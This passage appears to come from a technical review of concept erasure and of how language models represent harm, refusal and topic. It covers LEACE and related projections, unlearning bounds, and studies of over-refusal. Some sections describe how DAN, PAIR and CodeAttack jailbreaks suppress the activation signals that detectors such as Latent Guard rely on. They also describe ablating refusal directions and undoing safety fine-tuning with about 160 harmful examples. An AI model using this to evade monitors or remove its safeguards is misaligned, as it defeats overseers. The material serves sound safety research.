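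Bal also describes feature absorption, a different failure that Chanin and colleagues found in SAEs trained on language models. A general entry stops responding to some examples of its concept because a more specific entry responds to them instead. For instance, an entry for harmful requests might not respond to a question about nerve agents if another entry covers chemical weapons. A monitor that relied on the general entry would miss that question, and ablating the entry would not change the model's response to the question.

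## What erasing a correlated concept must cost

Once an engineer has used labels to find a direction for harm, they can remove that direction. Because harm and topic are correlated, the edit may also remove information about the topic. A better choice of projection can avoid some of this damage. The rest follows from the correlation, and several theorems give a lower limit on how large the remaining damage must be.

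### When linear readers cannot find a concept

Let X be an activation, and let Z be 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines X as linearly guarding Z if, for every convex loss function, no linear predictor b + wᵀX has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. It proves that X linearly guards Z exactly when harmful and harmless requests have the same mean activation.

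Suppose first that the two groups have the same mean. A linear predictor's average prediction for a group equals its prediction at the group's mean, so its average prediction is the same number for both groups. If the loss is convex, the average loss over each group is at least the loss from predicting that number for every member. Always predicting that number therefore does at least as well as the linear predictor.

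Now suppose the means differ, with μ₁ for harmful requests and μ₀ for harmless ones, and let p be the share of harmful requests. A logistic regression with w = 0 can do no better than guess p every time. At that guess, the gradient of its loss with respect to w is p(1 − p)(μ₀ − μ₁). This is not zero, so moving w a small step along μ₁ − μ₀ improves on the constant guess.

The vector δ = μ₁ − μ₀ is the difference-in-means vector before scaling. Ablating it equalises the two means on the prompts used to compute it, so one ablation is enough to guard a binary concept against linear readers at one layer. A nonlinear reader may still be able to recover the concept. For example, if a coordinate is +1 or −1 equally often for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, both means are zero, but the absolute value separates the groups perfectly. The later layers of a transformer are nonlinear and might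 recover the concept in this way.

### Why the least damaging projection is oblique

Any projection that sends δ to zero will guard the concept. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the mean squared distance between old and new:

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The matrix W = (Σ^½)⁺ "whitens" them, which means it rescales them so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. P is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened vector Wδ, and W⁺ (the pseudoinverse) undoes the whitening. For a binary concept and an invertible Σ, the formula simplifies, and it is then easy to compare with ablation:

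ablation: x′ = x − δ · δᵀx / (δᵀδ)

LEACE: x′ = x − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

Ablation and LEACE both subtract a multiple of δ. Ablation subtracts the activation's whole component along δ, including whatever other concepts contribute to it. LEACE first discounts the part of that component that the other coordinates predict. LEACE is therefore an oblique projection, because it moves points along δ onto a plane that is not perpendicular to δ.

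Belrose and colleagues give a small example. Let T and Z be independent, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let the activation be (T, T + Z). T could record whether a request is technical, and Z whether it is harmful. The difference in mean activation between Z = +1 and Z = −1 lies along the second axis. To erase Z, ablation sets the second coordinate to zero, for a mean squared change of 2. LEACE subtracts only Z and leaves (T, T), for a mean squared change of 1. A later layer that reads T from the second coordinate can still do so after LEACE but not after ablation.

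Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that ablation is the special case of LEACE in which the activations have mean zero and are white. Real activations are far from white. For example, Venkatesh and Kurapath found that the activations of Llama-3.1-8B vary substantially in only a small fraction of their dimensions.

In language models, the choice of projection greatly affects how much erasing a concept raises prediction loss. Belrose and colleagues removed linear information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer of seven models. LLaMA 7B's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, but to 3.24 with an orthogonal projection that removed the same directions. The latter is higher than the 2.90 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Removing random directions had no effect.

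Even the oblique projection did serious damage, and in two of the larger Pythia models the loss was higher than that of the frequency-only predictor. A model needs grammar to predict text, so the experiment does not show how much of the increase in loss came from damage to other information. Oblique projections can also lengthen activations. At some layers of some models the activations grew without limit, and Belrose and colleagues had to blend LEACE with an orthogonal projection to stop it.

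### The minimum loss under perfect erasure

A stricter goal is to leave nothing for any reader, linear or not. Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, call this perfect erasure and measure its cost in bits. The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty in X, and the mutual information I(X′; X) is the amount that the edited activation X′ reveals about the original. If X′ reveals nothing about the concept Z, then

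I(X′; X) ≤ H(X | Z)

(In their notation A is the concept and Z the edited representation, so the bound reads I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A).)

The proof is short. The edit uses only X, so once X is known, the label Z adds nothing about X′. Therefore I(X′; X) = I(X′; X, Z) = I(X′; Z) + I(X′; X | Z). The first term is zero by assumption, and the second is at most H(X | Z).

Chowdhury and colleagues also assume that activations and concepts take finitely many values, that there are more possible activations than concept values, and that no activation occurs both with and without the concept. The last assumption means the activation determines the concept's value, so H(X | Z) = H(X) − H(Z). Perfect erasure therefore removes at least as much information from the activations as the entropy of the concept, H(Z).

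Eight equally likely activations, four harmful and four harmless, hold log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. Whether an activation is harmful accounts for 1 bit, so an edit that fully erases this concept can keep at most 2. An edit reaches this limit if it pairs each harmful activation with a harmless one and maps each pair to its own point. An edit that keeps more than 2 bits also keeps some information about the concept, at least 0.5 bits if it keeps 2.5 in total.

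One bit is very little for a vector of several thousand numbers, so the bound alone is no cause for alarm. The trouble comes from correlation with something useful. Suppose that three of the four harmful activations concern chemistry and one concerns biology, while one harmless activation concerns chemistry and three concern biology. However an edit pairs them, at most two pairs can agree on the topic:

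| Harmful member | Harmless member | What the edited activation reveals about the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Chemistry | Chemistry |
| Biology | Biology | Biology |
| Chemistry | Biology | Nothing |
| Chemistry | Biology | Nothing |

The edit reduces the information about the topic from one bit to half a bit, and randomising the edit doesn't preserve any more. Nor does the edit remove the concept entirely, because anyone who knows from another source that a request in one of the last two rows concerns chemistry can infer that it is harmful.

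### Guarding harm overall and within each topic

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that a linear version of this conflict arises whenever the concept and the useful label are associated. Let W be the label to keep, such as "the topic is chemistry", and Z the attribute to erase, such as "the request is harmful". They measure the association by

β = P(W = 1 | Z = 1) − P(W = 1 | Z = 0)

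An eraser could guard Z over all requests, so that harmful and harmless ones have the same mean activation. It could also guard Z within each topic, so that the two means match among chemistry requests and, separately, among the rest. If β is not zero, an eraser that does both must remove all linear information about the topic.

To see why, take any linear score s of the edited activation. Guarding within topics means that the average of s depends only on the topic. Call it g₁ for chemistry and g₀ for everything else. A share P(W = 1 | Z = z) of each group concerns chemistry, so

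E[s | Z = z] = g₀ + P(W = 1 | Z = z)(g₁ − g₀)

Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives β(g₁ − g₀). Guarding Z overall requires this difference to be zero, so g₁ = g₀. The same holds for every linear score, so chemistry requests and other requests have the same mean activation, and no linear reader can separate them.

As an illustration (He and colleagues did not test language models), suppose that 90% of harmful requests concern chemistry and 10% of harmless ones do, so β = 0.8. Let a linear score average 1 for chemistry and 0 for other topics, whether or not the request is harmful. An eraser that guards harm overall has to close the gap between the group averages of 0.9 and 0.1. If it keeps the distance between topics at 1 within each group, it has to lower the scores of harmful requests by 0.8 relative to harmless ones:

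| Requests | Mean chemistry score before | Mean after guarding harm overall |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, chemistry | 1 | 0.2 |
| Harmless, chemistry | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful, other topics | 0 | −0.8 |
| Harmless, other topics | 0 | 0 |
| All harmful | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| All harmless | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Harmful chemistry requests now score barely higher than harmless requests on other topics. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance that a random harmful chemistry request outscores a random harmless request on another topic falls from 92% to 61%. The scores can also now be used to detect harm within each topic, because a chemistry request with a low score is probably harmful.

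He and colleagues also prove a nonlinear version. If the edited activation is independent of Z and β is not zero, then any score that is informative about W must depend on Z within at least one value of W. A zero β removes this conflict but does not guarantee that the activation is independent of Z within each value of W. For example, if W and Z are independent coin flips and the activation records only whether they match, the activation alone reveals nothing about Z, but the activation and W together reveal Z exactly.

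β also determines how much of the topic ends up in a difference-in-means direction. Suppose harm adds a vector h to the average activation and chemistry adds a vector t. Then δ = h + βt, which is h + 0.8t in this example. If h and t are perpendicular and equally long, ablating δ removes 39% of the topic vector's strength along its own direction. An engineer can avoid this by choosing harmful and harmless prompts with the same mix of topics, so that β = 0 in the sample and δ = h. The edit then leaves the topic alone, but a reader could still guess harm from topic in ordinary traffic, where β remains 0.8.

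Knowing a request's topic always reveals something about whether it is harmful, so an edit that preserves the model's knowledge of chemistry also leaves some information about harm. This is the right compromise for an engineer who wants to keep that knowledge, but it fails if the aim is to prevent any later computation from distinguishing harmful requests at all.

### Tests on chest X-rays and faces

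He and colleagues build the within-topic option into a method called TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE). It computes the covariance between activation and attribute separately for each value of the task label, then uses the LEACE formula to remove both resulting directions. Fitting the projection requires both task and attribute labels, but it can then be applied without them.

They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, using vectors from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. The two were strongly associated, with β at about 0.77. The scores below are AUROCs, the probability that a reader ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

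| Reader | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, detecting a collapsed lung | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Nonlinear, detecting a collapsed lung | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Linear, detecting a tube when the diagnosis is known | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Linear or nonlinear, detecting a tube when the diagnosis is known | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear reader's score by 0.176. TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of that loss without making tubes noticeably easier for the combined attacker in the last row to detect. The errors followed the same pattern as in the chemistry example. After LEACE, the linear reader was worse at detecting collapsed lungs with a tube than those without one, the reverse of the original order.

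Some of the remaining leakage comes from the limited sample, since both methods guarantee equal means only on the data used to fit them. To rule this out, He and colleagues also fitted the erasers on the same vectors they attacked. After LEACE, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis still scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnostic groups, which is the leakage that the theorem predicts. The scores after TC-LEACE were 0.502 and 0.483.

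The second test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones". He and his colleagues tested four image models on 85 pairs of attributes, most of them weakly associated. Their theory predicted that LEACE would do little damage for linear readers, averaging 0.011–0.014 across all pairs and 0.031–0.039 for the most strongly associated third. A formula that uses only measurements from before the edit explained 92–96% of the variation in this damage across pairs, so an engineer could estimate it in advance.

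TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the damage among the strongly associated pairs. It did very slightly more damage than LEACE among the weakly associated ones, presumably because it removes two directions where LEACE removes one. Over all 85 pairs, its advantage did not pass the significance test that He and colleagues fixed beforehand. After LEACE, attackers who knew the task label still scored 0.86–0.90, though most of this came from nonlinear readers, which neither method restricts.

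An earlier language experiment by Belrose and colleagues fits the same account. They erased gender from the final layer of BERT, an older text model, then predicted people's occupations from short biographies. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in the rate of correct predictions for the same occupation fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose back to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors. Erasure made the mean vectors of men and women equal overall, but not necessarily within each occupation.

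### Preserving the task or replacing the concept

SPLINCE, which Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, introduced under the name SPLICE, adds a second condition to LEACE. The edited activation must have zero covariance with the concept and exactly its original covariance with a chosen task label. For a binary concept, SPLINCE still subtracts a multiple of δ:

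x′ = x − δ · vᵀ(x − μ) / (vᵀδ)

LEACE uses v = Σ⁻¹δ. SPLINCE uses the v that changes the activations least among those perpendicular to the covariance between activation and task. No suitable v exists if that covariance is parallel to δ. SPLINCE keeps a linear task signal and guards the concept overall, so by the theorem of He and colleagues it must leave the concept readable among examples with the same task label whenever β is not zero.

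Holstege and colleagues also prove that the extra condition makes no difference in one common case. If someone trains a new linear classifier on the edited activations without regularisation, all projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions, because an invertible linear map connects any two of the edited versions and the classifier can compensate for the difference. The choice of projection matters when the layers that use the edited activations stay fixed, as they do when someone edits a language model's activations without retraining the rest of the model.

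The test used the last layer of three Llama models and sentences about professions. Some professions are male by stereotype, such as "plumber", and some by definition, such as "waiter" as opposed to "waitress". Before the edit, each extra point on the stereotype scale multiplied Llama 2 7B's odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6, where 1 would mean no influence. SPLINCE and LEACE both brought this multiplier to about 0.8. For factual gender, the multiplier was 15.7 before the edit, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE. In Llama 3 8B, the factual multipliers were 19.0, 7.7 and 13.4, in the same order.

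SPLINCE therefore kept more of the factual signal than LEACE in both models, but it exaggerated the signal in one and weakened it in the other, so preserving a covariance does not preserve behaviour exactly. Holstege and colleagues also report that the method sometimes fails in middle layers, where most edits to refusal take place.

MidSteer replaces a concept instead of erasing it. Let c₁ be the covariance between the activation and the source concept, such as toxicity, and c₂ the covariance with a target, such as helpfulness. The edit makes the new activation vary with the source label as the old one varied with the target label:

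x′ = x + (c₂ − c₁) · c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₁)

When c₂ = 0, this edit is LEACE. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that no other affine edit that meets the condition makes a smaller mean squared change. In Llama-2-7B-chat, switching toxicity to helpfulness lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and left scores for four unrelated concepts, such as mathematics, unchanged. A plain steering edit of the same nominal strength did not reduce toxicity and lowered the scores for the unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10.

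The helpfulness score stayed at 0.117, so the result is less of a switch than the name suggests. It also required five times the strength the theory prescribes, and the guarantee of minimal change applies only at the prescribed strength. In an image model, switching violence to peace at that strength cut the violence score from 99.6 to 6.0 but altered the images more than plain steering did. The method does not protect topics correlated with the source concept unless the engineer balances the data first.

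### A lower bound for unlearning in image generators

The results so far concern edits to activations. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, derive a bound that is meant to cover any method, including retraining. It concerns diffusion models, which generate an image from a text prompt by gradually removing noise, and the task of making such a model forget an object such as a horse:

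γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

- ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target.
- γ limits the average distance by which the edit moves activations for prompts about other concepts.
- κ is the share of the target's activation region that overlaps with the regions of other concepts. A concept's region consists of the activations, at one layer and one step of generation, for prompts that make the original model draw it, together with all points within a fixed radius.
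- L is the most that the probability of drawing a concept can change per unit of distance in activation space.

If a prompt originally produces a horse with probability 1, an edit that reduces this probability to ε must move the activation by at least (1 − ε)/L. A share κ of the horse region also belongs to donkeys, foals and other concepts, so their activations move too. If there is any overlap, no edit can erase horses perfectly and also preserve the other concepts perfectly.

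The proof assumes that a finite L exists and that successful erasure moves every activation in the target's region by some minimum distance. Neither is guaranteed; for example, an edit to the layers after the measured one could stop the model from drawing horses without moving the measured activations. The proof also needs a regularity assumption, because κ is a share of the target's region while γ is an average over prompts for all other concepts. If horses overlap heavily with donkeys and with nothing else, κ is large, but prompts about donkeys are a small part of that average.

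The experiments support the general pattern better than the exact formula. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen unlearning methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with five targets. Averaged over the targets, no method both suppressed the target in more than 90% of direct requests and kept more than 80% of the original accuracy on neighbouring concepts. STEREO, the most aggressive method, suppressed the target in 99.8% of requests but kept only 18% of the accuracy. UCE suppressed 81% and kept 89%, while TRUST, designed to limit damage to other concepts, suppressed 94% and kept 76%.

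Damage also grew with overlap. STEREO kept 32% of the accuracy on the neighbours of "castle", where the estimated κ was 0.27, and 2% for "dog", where it was 0.89. It moved the activations of dog's neighbours 3.4 times as far as those of castle's, close to the 3.3 ratio between their κ values. The trend was much weaker across five more targets and four methods, where average preservation fell only from 65% to 59% as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83. The estimates of κ are also unstable. The estimate for "castle" rises from 0.27 to 0.77 when Wang and colleagues measure it at an earlier generation step, although the ranking of targets changes little.

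### What applies to language models

The results on linear guardedness are algebraic and hold for any set of vectors, so overall and within-topic guardedness conflict in a language model's activations whenever harm and topic are associated in the data. The perfect-erasure bound also applies, provided we treat activations as taking finitely many values. Chowdhury and colleagues report that erasers based on their theory outperform earlier ones on text representations from GPT-4.

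It is harder to predict how much the erasure would harm a language model. In the X-ray test a nonlinear reader lost only 0.021, but He and colleagues trained that reader afresh on the edited vectors. A transformer's later nonlinear layers are not retrained after the edit, so the small loss may not carry over to them. The part-of-speech experiment, which also did not retrain the layers, found much greater damage, though it made the edit at every layer and removed a concept that the model uses for almost every word.

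The case for applying the diffusion bound is the weakest. Wang and colleagues tested it only on pictures of objects, not on harmful content. On FLUX, an image generator with a newer, transformer-based design, their estimate of κ was near 1 even for unrelated concepts. The bound's form would suit unlearning hazardous knowledge in language models, with virology as the target and the rest of biology as its neighbours, but using it for text would first require a measure of overlap that works inside a transformer.

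## Measurements of how refusal, harm and topic overlap

The damage an edit does depends on how strongly two concepts are associated and on which parts of an activation the later layers use. No theorem gives either of these for a trained model, so researchers have measured where models represent refusal, harm and topic. Most of these studies use open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and most rely on difference-in-means directions.

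### Harm at the end of the request, refusal after it

Chat software wraps each request in a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the user's last word. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when these tokens are missing. The decision to refuse therefore seems to form, at least in some cases, after the model has processed the whole request. The paper compares activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the template, in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

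Harm and refusal usually occur together, so the informative cases are a model's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues took one cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and another of harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster the mistakes were closer to:

| Mistake | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
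| Harmless request, refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations tend to group by harmfulness at the end of the request, but at the end of the template they tend to group by whether the model goes on to refuse. This is relevant to the Python question because the activations of a falsely refused request usually resemble those of a harmless one at the end of the request. That suggests that in most such mistakes, the model classifies the request correctly but refuses it anyway.

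But clusters like these can have a trivial cause. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports reading a harm direction at the same position in models from 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of them, the instruction's last token explained the prompts' projections on that direction. If a dataset's harmful prompts tend to end in a full stop and its harmless ones in a question mark, a direction that tracks punctuation will separate them. Harmful requests that the model answered will also fall on the harmful side, as they do in the table.

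Steering is a better test of whether harmfulness and refusal are separate. To get a harmfulness direction, Zhao and colleagues took activations at the end of the request and subtracted the centre of the harmless cluster from the centre of the harmful one. They took a refusal direction from the end of the chat template. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions is only about 0.1. Adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone cannot distinguish them.

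They therefore designed a "reply inversion" test, in which the usual words of refusal and agreement swap roles. After a description of what the user wants, the prompt asks "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request should now produce a word of agreement and a harmless one a word of refusal. The slides of Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

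| The user wants to make | Unsteered answer | After steering with the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| A bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changes the answer as expected from its name. The refusal direction leads to "No" even for the bomb request, where "No" means the request is harmless. A direction that strengthened the judgement of harm would have the opposite effect, so the two directions do different things.

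Zhao and colleagues also conclude that refusal steering leaves the judgement itself unchanged, but that conclusion is less certain. "No" is both a typical refusal word and the answer that means "harmless", so steering could alter the judgement and still produce "No". When a reader asked about this online, Zhao and colleagues described the refusal direction as one that elicits tokens that express refusal, which may be shallower than a decision to decline. They expected mixed results if the prompt did not dictate the two answers. A version with neutral answers, such as "A" and "B", would be a cleaner test.

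### A detector built on the harm reading

Latent Guard uses the same clusters to detect harmful requests. It classifies a new request by which cluster the activation at the end of the request falls in. A developer could block the requests it flags and have the model answer the rest, which would address both jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) and over-refusal.

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a model that Meta trained specifically to classify unsafe content. On jailbreaks that use persuasion against Qwen2, Latent Guard flagged 75% of the prompts and Llama Guard flagged 17.8%. A detector that flagged everything would have scored 100% on this test, but Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, so it was not flagging everything. Neither test measures how often it would raise false alarms in ordinary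 traffic, where harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones.

The detector's harm reading also barely changed when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. This is evidence of one-way functional separation, since training removed the refusals but left the models' judgement of harm in place.

### How the angle changes with depth

Whether harm and refusal look separate depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) computed a harm direction and a refusal direction at every layer from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the cosine similarity between the two directions peaks around layer 12 and falls over layers 20–28. Editing refusal in this model's middle layers would therefore mean working where it overlaps most with harm. Qwen2.5-7B has no comparable mid-layer peak, and the cosine similarity stays between 0.05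 and 0.17 through most of the network.

These low cosines are hard to interpret because the two directions come from the same prompts and differ only in token position. A model might represent one concept along different directions at different positions. Chua and colleagues examined this by extracting a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the response. In this pair, the harm direction runs from benign answers to harmful ones, and the refusal direction runs from harmful answers to refusals.

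In Llama at layer 27, each concept's prompt direction stayed aligned with its response direction, while the cosine between harm and refusal in the responses was 0.27. This supports a real difference between the concepts. Qwen's results at the same layer are evidence against one. The cosine between the prompt and response directions was only 0.31 for harm and 0.30 for refusal, but the cosine between harm and refusal in the responses was 0.69. In Qwen, position affected the direction more than the concept did. Chua and colleagues report a common structure across five model families, but acknowledge that the separation within prompts varies among them.

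The same measurements show a limit to Latent Guard. Successful jailbreaks affected Llama's prompt activations in three ways:

| Attack | Harm reading in the prompt | Refusal reading in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, which assigns the model a persona | High | Suppressed |
| PAIR, which rewords the request | Suppressed | High |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

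A detector that uses only the end of the request should catch DAN but miss PAIR and CodeAttack. Once the model began to answer, a strong harm signal returned for PAIR and a weaker one for CodeAttack.

Chua and colleagues then trained the models to activate both directions on harmful prompts and neither on harmless ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, average attack success fell from 43% to 9%, and over-refusal on XSTest fell from 10.9% to 3.5%. The average score on five ability benchmarks barely changed, from 66.8 to 67.0. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data cut attack success to 16% but raised over-refusal to 23.9%. Part of their method's advantage may come from its KL penalty on benign prompts, which the ordinary fine-tuning lacked.

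For the engineer with the Python problem, this suggests that tying refusal more closely to harm can work better than separating the two. But an attacker with access to the weights can undo this fix with about 160 harmful examples.

### Over-refusal sits inside the task

False refusals may not share a direction. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct harmless tasks with alarming content, such as translating into French a question about making chlorine gas. They counted a refusal to translate as an over-refusal. Their first dataset covered five tasks and produced 48 over-refusals, all in sentiment analysis (20) or translation (28).

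At each layer, Maskey and colleagues took the activations at the final token and computed two directions:

true refusal = mean of refused harmful prompts − mean of answered benign prompts

over-refusal = mean of refused benign prompts − mean of answered benign prompts

At layer 17 the cosine between the two was 0.41. To see what organises the activations, they used the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's average distance a to its own group with its average distance b to the nearest other group:

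s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. When prompts were grouped by task, the score peaked at 0.45 in layer 12, so a typical prompt was a little over half as far from its own group as from the nearest other group. When the prompts within each task were grouped by whether the model refused them, the score peaked at only 0.17, in a later layer. Over-refused prompts therefore lie within their task's cluster, close to the prompts the model answered.

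Maskey and colleagues compared the refusal directions of different tasks, using a larger dataset of 3,725 prompts and twelve tasks. In Llama, the best single direction captured 79.7% of the set of true-refusal directions but only 46.9% of the over-refusal directions. The gap was much smaller in Qwen2.5-7B (78.9% against 74.6%) and Gemma-3-4B (73.5% against 67.3%). Maskey and colleagues therefore regard the over-refusal result as established only for Llama. A single vector for false refusal, such as the orthogonalised one that Wang, Hu and colleagues use, should suit Qwen and Gemma better than Llama.

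They also tested whether the task structure matters for editing Llama. Global ablation removes the shared true-refusal direction from every prompt, while task-conditioned steering applies a task-specific correction.

| Edit | Over-refusal before and after | True refusal before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Global ablation | 55% → 25% | 65% → 20% |
| Task-conditioned steering | 55% → 0% | 65% → 30% |

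Task-conditioned steering did better on both measures, which supports the claim that false refusals depend on the task. But it still removed more than half of the correct refusals, so it does not solve the engineer's Python problem. The figures also come from single runs.

The separation looked much clearer with probes. A linear classifier could distinguish over-refused prompts from refused harmful ones almost perfectly from layer 1, where the model has done little more than look up the words. Maskey and colleagues warn that the two groups come from different datasets and use different vocabulary, so the classifier may detect those differences instead of two kinds of refusal. Wording also explains how a probe could identify the task with 80% accuracy at the first layer, since every translation prompt contains the same instruction.

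### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, collected 11 groups of prompts that call for some form of non-compliance or trigger it by mistake. Some groups contain prompts about hate speech, crime or professional advice. In others, the prompts treat the model as a human, require abilities it lacks or leave out necessary information. One group consists of the false refusals in XSTest.

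Each group's direction comes from 32 prompts in that group and 32 benign ones. In Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4–0.6, and a few were close to orthogonal. The safety directions formed one cluster, and those for missing abilities or information formed another.

The directions nevertheless had similar effects when Joad and colleagues used them for steering. Their test set contained 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. Adding any one of the 11 directions to Gemma raised refusals to 92–100% for the harmful prompts and 93–100% for the benign ones. Some of this similarity arises because a model that refuses nearly everything leaves no room for differences. At moderate strengths the effects were still distinguishable, and the safety directions raised refusals sooner as strength increased. The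 direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect on Qwen-7B-Chat, even at full strength.

The style of refusal did differ. The direction from requests that treat the model as human led to replies about being an AI, while the direction from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion.

In a simple model, directions can differ and still all cause refusal because they share a part that triggers it. Each unit direction is the sum of this common part, of length c, and a part specific to its kind, which is perpendicular to the common part and to the other specific parts. The cosine between any two directions is then c², so cosines of 0.4–0.6 correspond to a c of 0.63–0.77. Steering by α along any of the directions therefore moves the activation by 0.63α to 0.77α along the common part, which causes refusal if α is large enough.

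Ablation should be more selective under this model. If c² is 0.5 and the activation contains one kind of refusal, ablating the direction of another kind leaves half of the common part in place. The results broadly agree. After Joad and colleagues ablated a single safety direction from Gemma, it refused at most 15% of the prompts in each safety group, though it had refused all of them before. It still refused 34–45% of the prompts in the four groups about missing abilities, missing information or treating the model as human. Using sparse autoencoders, they also found a small set of features active across kinds of refusal, and a long tail of features specific to one or a few kinds.

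This fits the results of Zhao and colleagues. Joad and colleagues took their directions from activations just before the response begins. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at that point group by the model's behaviour, so different reasons for refusing could already have fed into a common refusal signal. They also found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do.

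The conflict with Maskey and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Joad and colleagues derived their over-refusal direction from XSTest, which consists of direct questions, so their result does not test whether false refusals in translation and sentiment analysis share a direction.

### What a cosine should be compared with

Several of these cosines need a baseline other than zero because the two directions are computed from a shared group of prompts. Joad and colleagues subtract the same benign average in ten of their 11 directions. If the averages for the benign prompts and two kinds of refused prompts were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the benign average to the other two would then be 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, whatever the prompts contained. Cosines of 0.4–0.6 are therefore weak evidence of a common refusal signal, and the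 support for one comes mainly from the steering results.

The two response directions of Chua and colleagues share the average for harmful answers, which is the end point of one and the starting point of the other. If the three groups were equidistant, the directions would have a cosine of −0.5, so the cosine of 0.27 in Llama indicates more overlap than it would if the baseline were zero.

| Directions compared | Study | Model | Cosine | Cosine for equidistant groups |
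|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and refusal in prompts | Zhao and colleagues | Llama 2 | About 0.1 | Not applicable |
| Harm and refusal in prompts | Chua and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, most layers | 0.05–0.17 | Not applicable |
| Harm and refusal in responses | Chua and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 27 | 0.27 | −0.5 |
| Harm and refusal in responses | Chua and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, layer 27 | 0.69 | −0.5 |
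| True refusal and over-refusal, 5 tasks | Maskey and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 17 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| True refusal and over-refusal, 12 tasks | Maskey and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| True refusal and over-refusal, 12 tasks | Maskey and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| Kinds of refusal | Joad and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Mostly 0.4–0.6 | 0.5 |

The baseline of 0.5 is only a rough guide for Maskey and colleagues' data, because the over-refused prompts are much closer to the answered prompts than the refused harmful prompts are. Their two values for Llama also show how much a cosine depends on the choice of prompts.

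### How topic gets into a harm direction

Harmful prompts in standard datasets tend to be about weapons, hacking and fraud, while harmless ones cover subjects such as cooking and travel. As in the earlier chemistry example, difference-in-means then returns the harm vector h plus part of each topic's vector. If a share pₖ of the harmful prompts and qₖ of the harmless ones concern topic k, whose vector is tₖ, the result is

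δ = h + Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ) tₖ

Let h have length 1 and each topic vector have length 2, with all of them perpendicular. If every harmful prompt is about hacking and every harmless one is about cooking, the topic part of δ has length √8 and the cosine between δ and h is 0.33. Spreading the harmful prompts evenly over four topics, and the harmless ones evenly over four others, raises the cosine to 0.58 and shortens the topic part to √2, which is still longer than h.

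Matching the topics would remove it in this example. But in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, Petrov (2026) found that topic-matched comparisons in one 2-billion-parameter model gave purer directions that had little effect on refusal.

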